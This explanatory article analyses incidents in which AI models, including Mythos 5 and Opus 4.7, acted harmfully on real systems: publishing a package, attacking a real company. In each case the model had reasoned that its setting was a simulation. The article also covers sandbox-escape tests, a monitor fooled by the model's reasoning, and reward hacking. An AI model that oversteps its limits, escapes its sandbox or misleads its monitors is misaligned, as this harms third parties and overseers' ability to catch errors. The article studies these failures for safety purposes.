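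The researchers then replayed the run from the moment before the model committed to publishing the package. Adding evidence that the internet was real raised the share of replays in which the model said it was real from about 11% to 88%, but the model still went ahead with publishing about 45% of the time, as it had without the extra evidence. Only an explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route.

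Claude Opus 4.7 failed in a different way, recognizing that it had reached a real company but assuming that the company was part of the exercise. The company's name nearly matched the fictional target's. In replays, more evidence that the company was real did not change how often the model acted against it, but a notice forbidding access cut that rate from about 69% to 23%. An internal research model also attacked a real system and stopped once it recognized the owner's name. When Anthropic replayed the same moment, however, the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of attempts.

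These runs show what happened on real systems, which no simulation can. But there are only seven of them, and Anthropic found them by searching for runs that had gone wrong. To estimate a rate, it would also need the runs that reached the internet and did no harm. The replays partly make up for the missing control group, because they change one piece of evidence and keep the rest of the record the same. But they begin partway through a run, so the record already includes the model's earlier misconduct.

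The account also comes mainly from the developer, Anthropic. It is unusually self-critical. Anthropic has published the Mythos 5 transcript for others to analyse and given METR wide access for an independent investigation. Until METR finishes that investigation, outsiders can check only part of the account.

### What the audits missed, and what the new tests measure

Anthropic had reported milder forms of reckless action and biased reasoning before these models' release, but its audits did not reveal anything this severe. The audits had never included a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signs about whether it was real and had no solution within the permitted limits. Earlier scores therefore gave little information about what a model would do when given a task it could not complete.

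Anthropic has since added three kinds of simulated scenario to its standard pre-release tests. The first is a misconfigured exercise that the agent can solve only by going out of bounds. The second is a task that the agent can't finish without probing or breaking out of its sandbox, the closed environment it is supposed to stay in. The table shows the share of runs with a severely harmful action in the first and an attempted escape in the second.

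| Model | Misconfigured exercise | Attempted escape |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

The escape test and the misconfigured exercises are meant to capture related tendencies, but they rank the models quite differently, so a developer who had run only one would have had a poor idea of the result of the other. Mythos 5.1 never tried to escape but took severely harmful actions in a third of the misconfigured exercises. In Anthropic's own figures, Sonnet 4.6 tried to escape more often than Mythos 5, although Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the worst model in both scenarios.

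The first scenario clearly distinguishes Mythos 5 from the other models, but not Opus 4.7, which attacked a real company yet scored lower here than the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. With 150 runs per model, much of that gap could be chance. A likelier reason for the low score is that Opus 4.7's error depended on a coincidence of names that the scenario doesn't reproduce. A test built from past incidents can therefore fail to identify a model that was involved in one of them.

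Anthropic cautions against reading the percentages as rates in real use, because the auditing model actively tries to provoke bad behaviour. The results are also hard to interpret because in every run with severe harm, the model correctly described at least part of the situation as fake. The PyPI incident is a reason not to excuse the result on that ground, since Mythos 5 gave the same justification there and was wrong.

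The third scenario imitates a July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, by OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation. METR concluded in August that the agents seemed to be mainly trying to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked. Anthropic tested eight of its production models in a simplified version of the scenario, and none carried out the attack. A variant of Opus 4.8 that the company had deliberately trained to hack rewards carried out the attack in 38% of runs, which fits the earlier finding that training on flawed graders can lead to wider misalignment.

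Biased reasoning can also mislead a grader. One of Anthropic's monitors, a language model that reviews records after the event, flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the PyPI run. When the researchers removed Mythos 5's written reasoning and left only its instructions, actions and results, the monitor flagged about half. The reasoning had led the monitor to treat the run as if nothing real was at stake. Removing the reasoning doesn't always help, because the monitor flagged nothing when the researchers did the same for the internal research model.

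Santos-Grueiro suggests adding evidence from inside the model, and Anthropic tried this. It used a tool that turns activations into descriptions in ordinary language. For 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 described its surroundings as simulated in its reasoning, the tool produced a signal of "this is real". The tool's descriptions are sometimes made up, so Anthropic treats the result as only weak evidence that the model's statements did not match its internal state.

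### Did different training environments help?

Anthropic found no single cause of the biased reasoning, but it hypothesises that changes to training environments have reduced it in newer models. These changes include removing tasks that reward unintended behaviour and adding what it calls alignment environments. In one of these, an obstacle makes the task impossible, and the model earns a reward only if it accepts failure without trying to get round the obstacle.

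Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with a few early environments of this kind and one without. Training for the second version also penalised unnecessary questions to the user. This version did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs. Employees found it much more usable, and Anthropic chose it for release. The company now calls leaving out the alignment environments a mistake. In the outer loop, Anthropic compared the two sets of environments by usability and disposition, but its measurements were only good enough to show a difference in usability.

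The best evidence for the hypothesis is a later experiment that started from a version of Mythos 5 partway through its training. Judging models rated that version's biased reasoning in 12 simulated scenarios from 1 (best) to 10, and the average was about 5.2. Further training with a broader set of alignment environments lowered the average to about 2.8, while the released Mythos 5 averaged about 4.1. Both models came from the same starting point, so this is close to a controlled comparison. But there was only one training run of each kind, so the experiment can't show how much two runs with identical environments would have differed.

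Average scores for biased reasoning have mostly fallen across released models. Most earlier models averaged between 4.5 and 5.9 on the same scale, while Opus 5 averaged 1.7 and Mythos 5.1 averaged 1.6. Mythos 5 is an exception, since it scored higher than its predecessor, Mythos Preview, which averaged 2.4. Anthropic had not tracked biased reasoning before the incidents, so nobody had selected the models for low scores on it, and in that sense this was a held-out test. But many things changed between models, and the trend can't show which of them affected the scores.

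Newer models also tend to be better at recognizing tests, which could raise their scores without changing how they act elsewhere. However, in the misconfigured exercise, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 concluded less often than Mythos 5 that they were in a simulation, which is some evidence against that explanation. Such scenarios are now part of the standard tests, so later models may do well on them because developers select for high scores, as happened with safety benchmarks in automated searches.

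A classifier found mild biased reasoning in roughly 2% to 4% of training episodes, most often an argument that the tests wouldn't check something. The rate did not rise during training, so Anthropic concludes that the environments don't directly reward the habit. The rate was also about the same for Opus 4.6 and Mythos 5.1, although their scores in the simulated scenarios were very different, so it was a poor predictor of how a model reasoned in harder situations.

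A rarer pattern more closely resembles the PyPI incident. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model did something reckless or dishonest and justified it by saying that the setting was simulated. In one case, it paid for a ticket with a colleague's card. These episodes were concentrated in tasks with imitation websites and applications, some of which had faults that blocked the intended solution. The model was right that the setting was simulated. Anthropic suggests that because much of its training takes place in such settings, the model may have learned to assume a simulation whenever it is unsure.

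Barber and Denain's interviewees describe how such faulty tasks could arise. A researcher at an AI laboratory complained that most builders of imitation websites "vibe code a buggy website which isn't useful", meaning they let a language model write the code with little checking. Barber and Denain cite a press report that simple replicas cost about $20,000, and one interviewee had heard of a price of around $300,000 for a faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack. Several interviewees named quality control as the main obstacle to producing more environments. Many of the interviewees sell environments, and their testimony doesn't show that any purchased environment caused Anthropic's problem.

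One employee of a company that builds environments estimated that requests for training environments outnumber requests for benchmarks by ten or twenty to one. Builders often don't know how their customers use the environments, so they can't easily check what a model learns from them. Barber and Denain list resistance to reward hacking, suitable difficulty and tasks that draw on common skills as desired qualities. An environment could have all three without anyone having checked how a model trained in it behaves when a task is impossible.
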